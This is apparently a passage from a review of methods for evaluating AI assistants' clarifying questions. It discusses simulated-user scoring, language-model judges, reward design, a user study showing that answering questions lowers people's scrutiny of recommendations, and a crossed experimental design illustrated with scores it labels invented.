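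After training on example conversations, Llama 3 asked about 68.1% of ambiguous requests, up from 0.3%, and still answered 98.7% of clear requests directly. But when it asked about an ambiguous request, its final answer was right only 28.4% of the time, so it both asked and answered correctly for only 19.4% of ambiguous requests. Qwen2.5 asked about 71.3% of ambiguous requests and answered 18.0% of those correctly, for an overall success rate of 12.8%.

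Su and Healey conclude that the models' main weakness is using the user's reply. Their scoring doesn't establish this, because it counts any question about an ambiguous request as the correct choice, even if the question is about the wrong thing. The simulated user gives the stored reply only if the question means the same as a stored question, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". Some of the wrong answers must therefore come from conversations in which the model never received the missing information. Su and Healey mention that a model may ask the wrong question.

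A third figure would separate the two causes. If m is the share of the model's questions that match the stored one, then:

P(right | asked) = m × P(right | match) + (1 − m) × P(right | no match)

Su and Healey report only the left side, so readers can't tell poor questions (a low m) from poor use of good replies (a low P(right | match)). Some failures may also be unrelated to clarification, since Llama 3 was right on only 38.0% of the clear requests it answered directly.

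### Ratings by language models

Researchers can have a language model rate the question itself instead of simulating a reply to it. In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro and colleagues prompted three copies of GPT-4o to act as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge. Each rated questions from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity, specificity and usefulness.

The judges rated questions from five sources, including the human-written ones in ClariQ. They gave the highest ratings to questions generated by GPT-4 with a varying temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and then filtered to keep the ten most promising. These questions averaged 8.4 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for the human-written ones. Thirty crowd workers who ranked a sample of the questions also put this source first and the human-written questions last, so the judges were not simply favouring text by other language models.

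The ratings were less reliable in other ways. When comparing pairs of answers, the judges agreed with people on overall quality in 75% of cases but on naturalness in only 53%. The three judges agreed closely with one another, but they were all the same model and would probably make the same errors.

Ratings also don't measure what happens after the user replies. The judges rated questions from the best source 3.8 points higher for usefulness than questions from GPT-4 with a simple prompt. In searches with simulated answers, the best source's questions put a relevant result first more often than GPT-4's with three search methods (by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points), but less often with T5 (by 4.9 points).

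Deng and colleagues trained one question writer with a language model's ratings as the reward, and another with a reward based on how much the user's reply raised the model's estimate of the true goal. Both were trained only on shop conversations. In the shop tasks, each raised the assistant's success rate from 16.5% to 18.3%. In the airline tasks, the one trained on ratings lowered it from 14.3% to 8.0%, while the other raised it to 17.3%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the drop amounts to about three tasks per run, but it still suggests that a question can be rated highly without helping the assistant.

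### What questions do to the people who answer them

All these tests treat the user as a source of answers, but answering a question may also change how carefully they check the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock.

The researchers had GPT-5 write 54 candidate questions, rated them and kept the best 18, three for each of six scenarios. Each participant worked through three scenarios. Half answered two questions per scenario before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the others saw it straight away. In two of the three scenarios, the recommendation broke one of the stated requirements. For example, a participant who needed a lock within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend one they could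 install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

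Participants who answered questions were happier but checked the recommendations less. They were most likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups.

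Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may consider a topic settled once they have discussed it, or may check less carefully because the recommendation fits their stated preference. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the answers always shaped the recommendation.

The effect is large enough to matter when estimating a question's value. If the acceptance rates held elsewhere, asking would have to reduce the share of faulty recommendations by a quarter (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75) to keep users from accepting more of them than they would without the question. The effect also weakens the assumption that users will correct the assistant's mistakes. A simulator that compares each answer with a stored intent would never show this effect.

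This study also used a fixed set of questions. Every question had passed the researchers' screening, and participants rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. The assistant always asked two questions, each with two possible answers. The results show how good questions affect users, but not whether poor ones would make users more careful or just more annoyed.

### Testing every policy with every source of questions

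A crossed design, in which researchers run every selection policy with every source of questions, can separate the effect of a policy from the effect of its questions. The sources should include a shared bank, each system's own generator and the other systems' generators. Everything else stays the same, including the requests, the simulated user and the model that gives the final answer. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test in which models chose from one another's questions, but the models never had to decide whether to ask.

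The score of policy i with source j then has four parts:

score(i, j) = overall average + effect of policy i + effect of source j + interaction(i, j)

The first two effects show how much better or worse than average a policy or source does across all its combinations. The interaction is whatever remains, such as a policy doing unusually well with one source. For two policies, A and B, and two sources, researchers can measure the interaction as A's lead over B with the first source minus its lead with the second.

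The scores in this table are invented. The cautious policy asks only when a question seems valuable, and the eager policy asks whenever the request seems unclear.

| Source of questions (invented scores) | Cautious policy | Eager policy | Eager policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bank | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| Strong generator | 0.76 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| Weak generator | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
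| Average | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |

The eager policy would do better in an experiment with only the shared bank, but a developer with the weak generator should choose the cautious one. The averages suggest that the choice hardly matters. The interaction between the bank and the weak generator is 0.06 − (−0.12) = 0.18, three times the difference between the policies on the bank. The better policy changes with the source of the questions, much as in the Rochester example, where a confusing question turned the threshold policy's lead into a loss.

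Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences. If each score has an independent standard error of s, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4s, and the interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard error of 2s. Suppose the scores of individual conversations have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 conversations per combination, s is 0.05 and the interaction has a standard error of 0.10, which is too large to measure an effect of 0.18 reliably. With 500 conversations per combination, the interaction's standard error falls to about 0.045. Using the same requests in all four combinations usually reduces it further.

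Even when policies share a question generator, they receive different questions once their conversations diverge. To compare policies on the same questions, researchers can save the generator's candidates for the first turn, give every policy that set, and report first-turn decisions separately from complete conversations. A model trained to decide whether to ask and write the question in one step is harder to include, because it may not be able to use another system's questions. Researchers can still test it as a whole and give its questions to the other policies.

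The source of the answers could be a third factor. Siro and colleagues tested human-written questions with both human and simulated answers, but GPT-4's questions only with simulated ones. That gap matters because with BM25, switching from simulated to human answers raised the share of relevant top results by 2.0 percentage points, twice the lead of GPT-4's best questions over the human-written ones. People would have to answer the new questions to fill the gap, but a random sample from each combination of policy and question source would be enough to check whether the simulator changes how the combinations rank.
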